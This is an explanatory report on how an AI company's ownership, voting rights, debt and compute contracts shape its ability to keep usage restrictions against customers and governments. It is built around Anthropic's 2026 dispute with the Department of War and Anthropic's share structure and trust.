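# How an AI company's capital structure affects its power to refuse customers and governments

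## What a usage restriction is and what makes it costly to keep

On February 24, 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to allow the military "all lawful uses" of the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to lift either restriction.

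A usage restriction is a developer's rule that customers may not use its model for certain things. Sellers of technology often impose such limits, on particular countries or industries or on use by children, as Chatham House observed in *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). The stakes are higher with AI, partly because the same general-purpose model can draft a memo or help pick a target, and partly because the customers most eager to lift a restriction are sometimes the ones best placed to hurt the company. Whether a developer can keep refusing them depends on what its leaders believe and on how it is financed, including who owns its shares, whom it owes money, and what it has promised to buy.

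### Where a restriction sits

Two federal courts ruled on the Anthropic dispute, one for each side, and both described how the company limits Claude. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals counted "three distinct kinds of restrictions", starting with those inside the model. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed training, safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time, and a usage policy that users agree to. To work out what a refusal costs, it is more useful to sort the restrictions slightly differently, into contract terms, company policy and the trained model, because a company gives way differently on each.

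A contract term binds one customer, and the company can lift it with a signature. The district court found that the usage policy that applied to the Department of War (the government's current name for the Department of Defense) was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Department used the model. If the Department had broken the term, the company could have complained, sued or declined to renew the contract.

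Company policy applies to everyone who has not negotiated different terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using Claude to develop weapons or to track people without their consent, including for battlefield management, and the company may throttle, suspend or terminate the access of anyone it suspects of a violation. The real-time safeguards are more or less part of company policy too, since they are tools for enforcing it. Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and it has reserved the right to tailor the restrictions for certain government customers if it judges that the remaining safeguards are adequate.

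Restrictions trained into a model work without anyone monitoring its use. Anthropic has blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit, and trains it to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles. Training can also cause unintended refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic worked out a fix. A developer has to change the model or build another one to lift such a restriction, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, its line for national security customers.

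A company can also loosen the restrictions in a contract but keep technical control over the system, so a customer may still be unable to use it in a way the contract allows. OpenAI signed a contract allowing the Department to use its system "for all lawful purposes", but *Our agreement with the Department of War* also describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safety software and can update it.

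### Who gets the money and who gets the vote

A company's capital structure is the mix of shares, debt and long-term commitments that funds it, along with the rights attached to each. A cash-flow right entitles its holder to a share of the profits, or of the price if someone buys the company. A control right, such as a vote, a board seat or a veto, lets its holder make or block a decision. Investors often hold one kind of right without the other.

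The founders of Tern, an invented company, hold 10 million shares with ten votes each, and outside investors hold 40 million shares with one vote each. The founders therefore have 20% of the cash-flow rights but about 71% of the votes. Tern also owes a bank $500 million, and the bank can demand early repayment if annual revenue falls below $400 million. Revenue is now $450 million.

A customer worth $100 million a year then tells Tern to lift a restriction or lose the business. The investors would bear four-fifths of any lost profit, but they cannot outvote the founders, who would bear one-fifth. So far the refusal looks safe. But losing the customer takes revenue down to $350 million, and the bank, which owns no shares and has no vote, can now call in the loan. Unless Tern has $500 million to hand or can borrow it elsewhere, the decision has passed to the bank. (The bank might well prefer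 to wait, since a lender that calls in a loan the borrower cannot pay may not get much back.)

In this report, *leverage* means the power to impose a loss on a company that refuses. In finance the word usually means borrowing. Tern's borrowing does, however, make its customer's leverage much greater than $100 million a year would suggest.

### Offers, threats and orders

Pressure on a company takes several forms that are easy to confuse. One way to distinguish them is to ask what position the company would be in if nobody had made the demand.

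A customer may offer new business if the company drops the restriction, and a company that declines is no worse off than before. A customer may also threaten to withdraw something the company already has, such as an existing contract. Suppliers can similarly threaten to withdraw credit, and investors can threaten to withhold promised money. If the company receives a legal order, it must comply by law, and courts can punish it for refusing, however rich it is.

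Hegseth's ultimatum threatened Anthropic with both a legal order and secondary pressure, meaning pressure on a company through its customers, suppliers or investors. By the district court's account, he said that if Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier's products from their systems and contracts. Alternatively, the Department might invoke the Defense Production Act to order Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The designation is harder to classify than an order because it is an official act with legal force, yet it does not require the supplier to do anything. It is secondary pressure because it makes other people stop buying, and it hurts in proportion to how much the company needs them.

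Whether a customer's proposal is an offer or a threat also depends on the company's finances. A lab can turn down a $200 million contract much more easily if it would merely like the money than if it has already signed for data-center capacity in reliance on that revenue, even if the customer uses exactly the same words in both cases.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for thinking that any of this matters runs as follows.

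1. Refusing a customer, an investor or a government can cost a company money.
2. Capital structure helps determine who can impose that cost, who inside the company decides whether to bear it, and how long the company can last.
3. A refusal holds only while the people who decide are willing to bear the cost and the company is able to.
4. So capital structure affects whether a refusal holds.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A company asking for emergency relief has a strong incentive to give a high estimate. The judges denied the request in April 2026, but they still acknowledged a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".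 Premise 2 can be checked mostly by reading share registers and loan agreements, and Tern is an example of one way it can come true.

The argument is more exposed where it assumes that money decides such choices. On the day Hegseth announced the designation, Anthropic declared in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Words like these are cheap in general, but the company had by then let the deadline go by and knew roughly what was coming. Google's withdrawal in 2018 from Project Maven, a military AI program, is awkward in another way. What drove it was an internal revolt, as Breaking Defense recalled in *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), and no customer or investor had to lift a finger. (By the summer of 2025 Google held a Pentagon AI contract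 worth up to $200 million, so the revolt had a limited shelf life.)

The premise that money decides becomes nearly a tautology if angry employees count as a financial cost, so a weaker claim seems better. Conviction may determine whether a company wants to refuse, but its finances determine whether it can still make payroll a year later, and its voting rights determine whose convictions it acts on.

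The argument also assumes that governments need financial channels to influence a company. If a state can compel a company through legislation or orders, it hardly matters who holds the shares. The state can also buy from another company. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, predicted that if Anthropic held firm, the government would "simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". That is a good point about whether a refusal changes what the state does, but a company can keep refusing even if the state buys elsewhere. Orders need a statute behind them and courts can strike them down, so officials have some reason to try financial pressure first. Hegseth threatened both and chose the designation, but that is only one case, and the objection remains serious.

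### A test with numbers

A company deciding whether to refuse can start with a sum. List each loss that refusal might bring, multiply it by its probability, and add up the results:

E = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Each L is a possible loss from refusing, p is the probability of that loss, and E is the expected loss. C is the cost of complying, which includes losing customers and staff who leave in protest, changing the model, and dealing with further demands if the first one succeeds. Refusing is worth it on average if E is smaller than C.

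Whether the company would survive refusing is a separate question. It would survive if its cash in hand and secure income together cover its fixed obligations until the dispute ends. Secure income is income that would continue even if every threatened loss came true.

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, each take in $1 billion a year. A government demands that each lift a usage restriction, and each expects the dispute to last two years. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

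| Possible loss over two years | Size | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government cancels its contract | $300m | 90% | $270m |
| The government's contractors stop buying | $500m | 40% | $200m |
| The next share sale raises less | $100m | 30% | $30m |
| Total | | | $500m |

Both labs put the cost of complying at $600 million. On average refusing costs less, so on this reckoning both should refuse.

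The two labs differ in what they owe. Alder has $500 million a year in unavoidable bills, including payroll and rent. Birch has the same bills plus a take-or-pay commitment, which requires it to pay $400 million a year for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. Each lab has $400 million in cash, and neither is counting on the share sale to pay its bills. If the government and its contractors all leave, each lab will still have $600 million a year in revenue.

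| Over two years, if every customer at risk leaves | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | $400m | $400m |
| Secure income | $1,200m | $1,200m |
| Fixed obligations | $1,000m | $1,800m |
| Left at the end | $600m | −$200m |

Birch is profitable in ordinary times, but during the dispute it burns $300 million a year and runs out of cash after sixteen months, eight months before the dispute ends. Officials who know about its commitments don't need to threaten it any harder than they threaten Alder, because they can wait for its cash to run out.

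The result is sensitive to the probability that the contractors leave. If that probability rises from 40% to 60%, the expected loss reaches $600 million, equal to the cost of complying. Above 60%, both labs should give in, but nobody knows such a probability to within twenty points. The losses also tend to occur together, since a government angry enough to cancel its own contract is more likely to pressure its contractors too. If the probability of each loss stays the same, this doesn't change the expected loss, but it does make the worst case, which would ruin Birch, more likely.

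Some people will not assign a value to complying at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Department wanted. For a lab run on that principle, the comparison of E with C is irrelevant, and all that matters is whether it can survive refusing.

### Why a government might be right to insist

This arithmetic does not show that refusing is right. The government may have the better claim, and the argument for that claim does not depend on trusting Hegseth.

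The argument against company usage restrictions starts with accountability for the use of force. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funds, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of a private lab. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War who negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that Congress writes bills and agencies write regulations, and that a company adding its own policies on top is "not democratic". Nathan Leamer (2026), in an opinion piece for the Washington Times, pointed out that radar, jet engines and GPS all reached the military without a corporate veto over their use. Rozenshtein thought the threatened designation disproportionate, but he gives perhaps the neatest version of the argument, that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then tell the Pentagon which missions it could fly.

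The argument gets stronger when the political sides are reversed. Rozenshtein asks readers to imagine a different administration in 2029 and a supplier, say Elon Musk's xAI, that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who cheered Anthropic would presumably side with that government. If suppliers may set the limits of lawful state action, the power goes to whichever suppliers the state relies on, whatever their owners' views.

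*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know beforehand that it will work, and a scrupulous supplier can disrupt those plans as badly as a dishonest one.

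If anything, capital structure strengthens the complaint, because the arrangements that help a company resist a government also shield it from everyone else. At Tern, a few founders with a fifth of the economic stake could impose a limit on national policy that neither investors nor voters could overturn.

This is a strong case for letting the state buy from someone else, and Rozenshtein reaches roughly that conclusion: Anthropic can keep its red lines, the Pentagon can find another vendor, and "neither side gets to conscript the other". The case for punishing a company that refuses is much weaker. "Veto" also seems the wrong word when rivals are willing to sell, and Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors to choose from. But switching takes time. The Clearinghouse notes that the Department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months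 even as it barred contractors from using the company. This suggests that the Department had no ready substitute for a while.

The appeal to democracy is strongest when a legislature has decided something. Congress has imposed some reporting requirements on military AI but few substantive rules, and Rozenshtein observes that existing surveillance law was written long before software could monitor millions of people at once, so "lawful" covers more than it used to. He wants Congress to write the rules itself. Those rules would bind the Pentagon regardless of which company it bought from or who owned that company's shares.

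## Who holds the votes inside an AI company

Until Congress writes such rules, each developer sets its own, and whoever controls the developer can change them. Investors have the most obvious reason to want a change because, as at Tern, they usually bear most of the cost of losing a customer. Corporate law ordinarily lets them replace directors who cost them money.

### What an investor can do about a refusal

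A fund that owns 10% of an AI developer may object to a usage restriction that is about to lose the company a government contract. The fund can vote for directors who would drop the restriction. If it invested early, it may have negotiated a board seat, or a veto over new share sales that it can use to hold up the next funding round until management gives way. It can sue the directors for neglecting shareholders' interests. It can also refuse to invest again and tell other funds why.

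If the fund's shares have no vote, it cannot elect directors, and it has a board seat or a veto only if the company granted one separately. It can still sue, because that right comes with owning the shares. It can also threaten not to invest again, as could a fund that owns no shares, but the strength of that threat depends on how much the company needs money.

Anthropic is harder to sue than most companies because it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its stock market listing, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, explains that this status shields the board from angry investors when it makes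 a safety decision that shareholder value alone would not justify. Shareholders can still challenge in court how the directors weighed these interests, but they would struggle to win. Delaware law, which governs the company, protects directors who informed themselves, had no personal stake and reached a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of stock.

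| Class | Main holders | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which has one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
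| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Someone who bought a Class A share in the offering got a vote that is close to decorative. Anthropic warned in the filing that such holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", a passage quoted by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together come to roughly a tenth of the company. Their control does not depend on keeping those shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and according to Lichtenberg a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. New stock does not dilute it either. (Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not one of the seven, as Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann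 is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, pointed out.)

The founders control the Class F share's votes only when most of them agree on how to cast them. Otherwise, the votes follow the split among Class A holders. If the founders are deadlocked over a board candidate whom 70% of Class A votes favor, the Class F votes also divide 70 to 30, and the public shareholders have in effect decided the election. An investor who wants to change Anthropic's direction would therefore do better to wait for a deadlock among the founders than to buy more shares. The Class F share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

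Amazon and Google have large stakes but no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts their holdings at 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, before a small dilution from extra shares the underwriters bought. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon could pass on votes it cannot use itself. This would not weaken the founders' control, because the Class A shares would still hold 49.9% of the vote in total, split among more shares.

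Investors had more formal power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the charter in force that October, under which holders of voting preferred stock elected one of the seven directors, common shareholders elected two and the trust elected four. The preferred holders' director was Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. If she did not approve certain issues of new stock, existing investors gained protections against dilution. Under the new charter, the general vote fills three seats and the founders hold a majority of that vote, so the investors gave up the only seat that was reliably theirs.

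Anthropic's shareholders apparently knew they were giving up a vote on who runs the company. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking them to approve the founders' special share. Presumably they thought a listing at more than a trillion dollars was worth more to them than that vote.

### Who could lift a restriction

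*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) traces the short chain of command over a contract's usage restrictions from the shareholders to the board, which supervises management, and then to the executives and staff who decide how to train and deploy Claude. The trustees do not approve individual products, and the S-1 denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. So Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could probably agree to loosen a contract's usage restrictions without asking shareholders. Forcing him to do so would ordinarily require the support of four of the seven directors.

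Anthropic's trust is the only body that elects four directors. It influences the company mainly through the directors it picks, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as able to stop company decisions, which sounds like a veto. The charter examined by loops also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust's directors could object in time. The examples that loops gives do not include changing the terms for one military customer.

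The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is also weaker than it looks, because one of the four belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the move and put it to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explained that Nasdaq would normally require independent directors there, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's control of the board. The trust can therefore fill three seats freely, the founders can fill three, and the employees could decide a dispute over the designated seat.

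Vacancies also affect who controls the board. When loops wrote in October, one of the trust's seats had been empty since May, which left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties. If the two groups had split over whether to overrule the chief executive, Dario Amodei, he would have cast the deciding vote himself unless he had a conflict of interest.

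### Who could remove the trust

Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders created the trust because they believed AI might soon become immensely powerful. They wanted people with expertise in AI and ethics to gain, over time, the power to elect most of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. These provisions offer little protection if shareholders can abolish the trust whenever they dislike what it does.

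*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made that objection before the listing, when the trust elected only one of five directors. It argued that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, that the details were secret, and that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. An update welcomed the news that the trust would soon elect three of the five directors, but still raised the concern about investors' power over the trust.

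The trust still had some power, even though investors could abolish it. To do so, they would have had to assemble a large majority and publicly dismantle a body that the company had advertised as a safeguard, probably while the trustees resigned in protest. The trustees could get some concessions because investors would want to avoid this. That leverage would not have helped much in a dispute that threatened the whole company, because the embarrassment would then have mattered little by comparison.

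The rule for amending or ending the trust is the least settled part of the structure, and accounts of it conflict. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reported in June that a 2026 paper by the law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argued that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove its directors. In October, loops found no such provision in the charter. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the consent of both the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholder, so any way of removing the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the later filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

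These accounts partly describe different documents. Fried and Reiter wrote before the public filing, and loops wrote about a charter that the listing has since replaced. Mowshowitz's reading is the most recent and fits the employees' separate class of stock and their role in disputes over the designated director. It doesn't establish what majority of employees the founders would need, or whether they could abolish the trust as well as overrule it in particular cases.

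The listing changed who is best placed to threaten the trust. The original complaint was that investors could end the trust whenever they liked. If ending it takes a majority of the general vote, outside investors can't do so alone, because the Class A shares together carry only 49.9%. The founders now look like the bigger threat, at least while they agree with each other and have the staff's support. Once enough founders have left, the trust becomes the dominant power. The rest of the board would then serve staggered three-year terms, so even a determined majority of shareholders could only gradually replace the directors it elects.

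### OpenAI's board had the votes in 2023

OpenAI is a rare case in which people with full legal control of a company used it against the wishes of nearly everyone else. In 2023 the directors of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, and the investors who had funded that business could not vote them out. On November 17 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors in response. Four days after the firing, Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

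OpenAI's directors reversed their decision to fire Sam Altman even though nobody had outvoted them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main investors. The directors could have stuck to their decision, but they would have kept legal control of a company with a lot of code and almost no staff. Microsoft did not need a vote to bring about the reversal, because it could offer the staff jobs.

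The board's formal control failed within a week, but it is less clear what this implies for usage restrictions. The board was trying to remove a popular boss and had explained itself badly, and an independent review later found a breakdown in trust. The employees were defending Altman, not responding to a customer's demand. At Google in 2018, by contrast, the staff revolt over Project Maven pushed the company toward a refusal. A developer whose engineers believe in a restriction may be able to keep it even under heavy pressure from investors, and may find it hard to drop. Knowing who holds the votes is not enough to predict which side the staff will take.

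OpenAI has since reorganized. In October 2025 its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that bear on safety. Formally, the Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust, which elects only four of seven directors. However, nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so mostly the same people would be making a decision and considering whether to veto it. This makes another public showdown unlikely, and it is hard to imagine the Foundation blocking a contract that the company's board had just approved.

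Another difference is that Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, whereas the OpenAI Foundation received about a quarter of OpenAI in the restructuring. If OpenAI refused a customer and its value fell, the Foundation would have less to spend on its charitable work. This might make its directors more careful about which restrictions are worth the lost money, or it might make them reluctant to refuse anyone.

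OpenAI also still wants money from investors. The company had not gone public by early December 2026, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported that it had lowered its target for a private valuation to $1.25 trillion. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the state attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the governance structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable price. Investors who have not yet bought shares could get the rules changed in this way by declining to pay enough for them.

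### The Ben & Jerry's problem

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter think that arrangements like these, which let "mission guardians" override investors for the sake of a company's purpose, can hurt that purpose. Guardians do not bear the losses their decisions cause, and investors cannot easily remove them, so sooner or later they may make a decision that harms investors or staff more than those groups will accept. The people harmed then look for a way around the guardians, and the mission can end up worse off than if nobody had tried to protect it.

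The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted an independent board that chose its own members and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the Israeli licensee's license. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states pulled pension money out of Unilever, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

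Fried and Reiter read OpenAI's crisis the same way. The directors who worried about safety lost their seats, Altman stayed, and several prominent safety researchers eventually left. They preferred Anthropic's design because they believed investors could terminate the trust. Fried argued that trustees who know investors can remove them will back down before a dispute reaches that point, so they can push the company in a certain direction, but not too far.

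The ability to remove the trustees understandably appeals to investors. It is less reassuring to anyone who wants a restriction to survive, because earlier critics thought it made the trust powerless. If Fried is right that guardians yield to avoid removal, they will yield first on the most expensive refusals. His account of the removal rule also predates the founders' special share, which makes it much harder for outside investors to act without the founders.

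There is also little evidence for a general pattern. Gioino counts only three companies that have ever had such guardians, and Anthropic's have not yet been tested. Unilever also sells soap, food and many other products, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in its value was due to ice cream. Still, both of the guardians' big decisions ended in defeat, even though they had the legal right to make them.

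### Founders without a trust

Most technology companies with unusual voting rights give them to founders rather than guardians. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. At Alphabet, Google's parent, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes through shares with ten votes each. At SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in 2026, Elon Musk has significant voting power through two classes of stock, according to the brokerage Webull.

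Founder control is a poor guide to what a company will refuse. Google's two founders held most of the votes both when the company left Project Maven and when it later went back to working for the Pentagon, and outside shareholders could not have forced either decision. xAI has no equivalent of the trust's four directors, so a usage restriction there depends even more heavily on one person's opinion of it.

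### What Anthropic's investors did in 2026

During the Pentagon dispute, the founders' 50.1% did not yet constrain Anthropic's investors. Investors' private advice to the company about settling is poorly documented, and there is no public sign that any of them used a vote, a veto or a board seat to force the issue. Their funding is better documented. On May 28, three months after the ultimatum expired, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

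This is decent evidence that the refusal did not frighten off investors as a group, but weaker evidence that they approved of it. They may have expected Anthropic to win in court or reach a deal, or thought the business was growing fast enough for the Pentagon not to matter. Investors might have reacted very differently to a company with slower growth.

Investors would now find it harder to pressure Anthropic by threatening to withhold money. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion before the listing, and Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Its contractual commitments for the twelve months from the end of September are about $70.7 billion. Anthropic could therefore go some time without raising more money, although its longer-term commitments are far larger.

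If the Pentagon repeated its demand today, Anthropic's outside shareholders could not force the company to accept, even if they all acted together, as long as the founders stayed united. They also could not stop Amodei if he decided to accept. The law that protects directors who put safety ahead of profit would also protect directors who concluded, after careful thought, that arming the military served humanity better.

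The trust's directors could still try to stop him, but the trustees have no instruction to favor refusal. They are a global health executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. It is hard to predict how these four would view a dispute over autonomous weapons.

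None of these voting rights would make a customer keep buying, stop a government from blacklisting the company, or bind its suppliers. Amazon and Google have no general vote they could use to oppose a usage restriction, but Anthropic still needs their computers.

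## Computing power financed by suppliers

Amazon and Google sell Anthropic much of the computing power it uses to train and run Claude, and both have invested billions of dollars in the company. This is supplier financing, meaning investment or credit from a company that also sells the recipient computing power or chips. Labs accept it because computing is their biggest expense and few other investors can provide that much money. But it lets one company punish a lab for refusing a request by withholding money, computing power, or both.

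### How the money goes round

Amazon's agreement with Anthropic in April 2026 follows the usual sequence. Amazon bought about $5 billion of non-voting shares, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Anthropic pays Amazon out of its revenue and the money it has raised, including Amazon's investment. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can draw up to $15 billion more from Amazon, $5 billion at a time, as it reaches agreed milestones for computing capacity. Amazon also sells Claude to its own cloud customers, so money flows in both directions.

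Amazon profits from its stake in Anthropic as well as from selling it computing power. It booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to company filings cited in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Its holding was then worth $74.2 billion on paper, made up of $42.2 billion in convertible notes and $32 billion in non-voting preferred stock.

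Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google are only partly circular, the term critics use when a supplier seems to be paying for its own sales. If Anthropic draws everything available under the April agreement, Amazon will have put in $20 billion, less than a fifth of the minimum Anthropic will pay it. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March and may provide up to $20 billion more, for a total of about a quarter of Anthropic's minimum spending with Google. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers and other investors.

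### What a supplier could do with each term

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts are take-or-pay commitments. If it spends less than the agreed minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The Microsoft contract is similar, except that Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

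Take-or-pay contracts make other people's threats against Anthropic more serious, as they did for Birch, the invented lab that ran out of cash when its customers left. None of this gives a supplier a say in how people use Claude, and Anthropic owes Amazon the same amount whether or not it refuses the Pentagon. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. A government that frightened those customers could reduce Anthropic's income within weeks, while the computing bill stayed the same.

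Tying investment to milestones gives a supplier a little more power. Google can defer some of its promised investment in Anthropic if the lab misses revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has always beaten so far. If a refusal drove away enough customers to make Anthropic miss a target, Google could defer investment just when the lab needed the money, without mentioning the refusal.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Most of Amazon's notes have already converted, but $6.2 billion of them could not, because the new shares would have taken Amazon above an ownership cap that it can waive. When those notes fall due, Amazon can take repayment in cash or by paying Anthropic less under their other agreements. Anthropic is not short of money, and $6.2 billion is about 5% of what it had on hand at the end of September. A lab that was short of money might concede a lot for an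 extension.

Convertible notes also account for most of Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year. The notes rose in value with the company's shares, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months.

Anthropic also leases chips. *Anthropic's S-1*, from Augment, describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, syndicated by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Under the deal, a company created for the purpose buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Lessors can usually take equipment back if the lab stops paying rent, but a lab that pays on time can refuse any customer or government.

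Leases are more vulnerable before the chips arrive, because a lender still has to agree to provide the money. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that some of its providers depend on outside financing, and that without it capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". About $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to one provider, Lambda, ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility. A bank nervous about the government's dispute with Anthropic could decline to lend to such a provider, and Anthropic would then lose capacity even though no supplier had threatened it.

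An exclusive contract makes all these problems worse because the lab cannot switch suppliers. OpenAI was in roughly this position with Microsoft until January 2025, and Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts until October 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, buys from several clouds and runs Claude on three main families of chip.

The most important contract term is the supplier's right to stop service. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it terminate immediately to comply with the law or with requests from governmental entities, so an official who wanted Amazon to drop an ordinary customer would not need to go to court first. A customer spending $110 billion negotiates its own contract, and Anthropic may well have had that clause removed or narrowed.

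### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Totals drawn from Anthropic's filings range from $276 billion to $901 billion, mostly because readers counted different things. The October filing left the company's own total blank, so journalists added up the contracts it described. Two amendments in November supplied a figure.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, as of November 2 |
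| $389.9 billion | October's minimums for the same three, plus the most Anthropic might pay SpaceX |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud commitments, including smaller providers such as Nscale and Lambda |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud commitments plus chip leases |
| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz's estimate of all computing commitments |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases, as of November 10 |

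Kahn's figures of $475 billion and $750 billion both seem to include the SpaceX contracts in full, although either party will be able to cancel them in 2027. Anthropic's own total was $895.4 billion on November 2, but about $213.8 billion of that was conditional or open to termination, leaving roughly $682 billion that was not.

The payments stretch over nearly two decades. The schedule below follows EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and the yearly averages assume even payments within each period.

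| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | About $30 billion |

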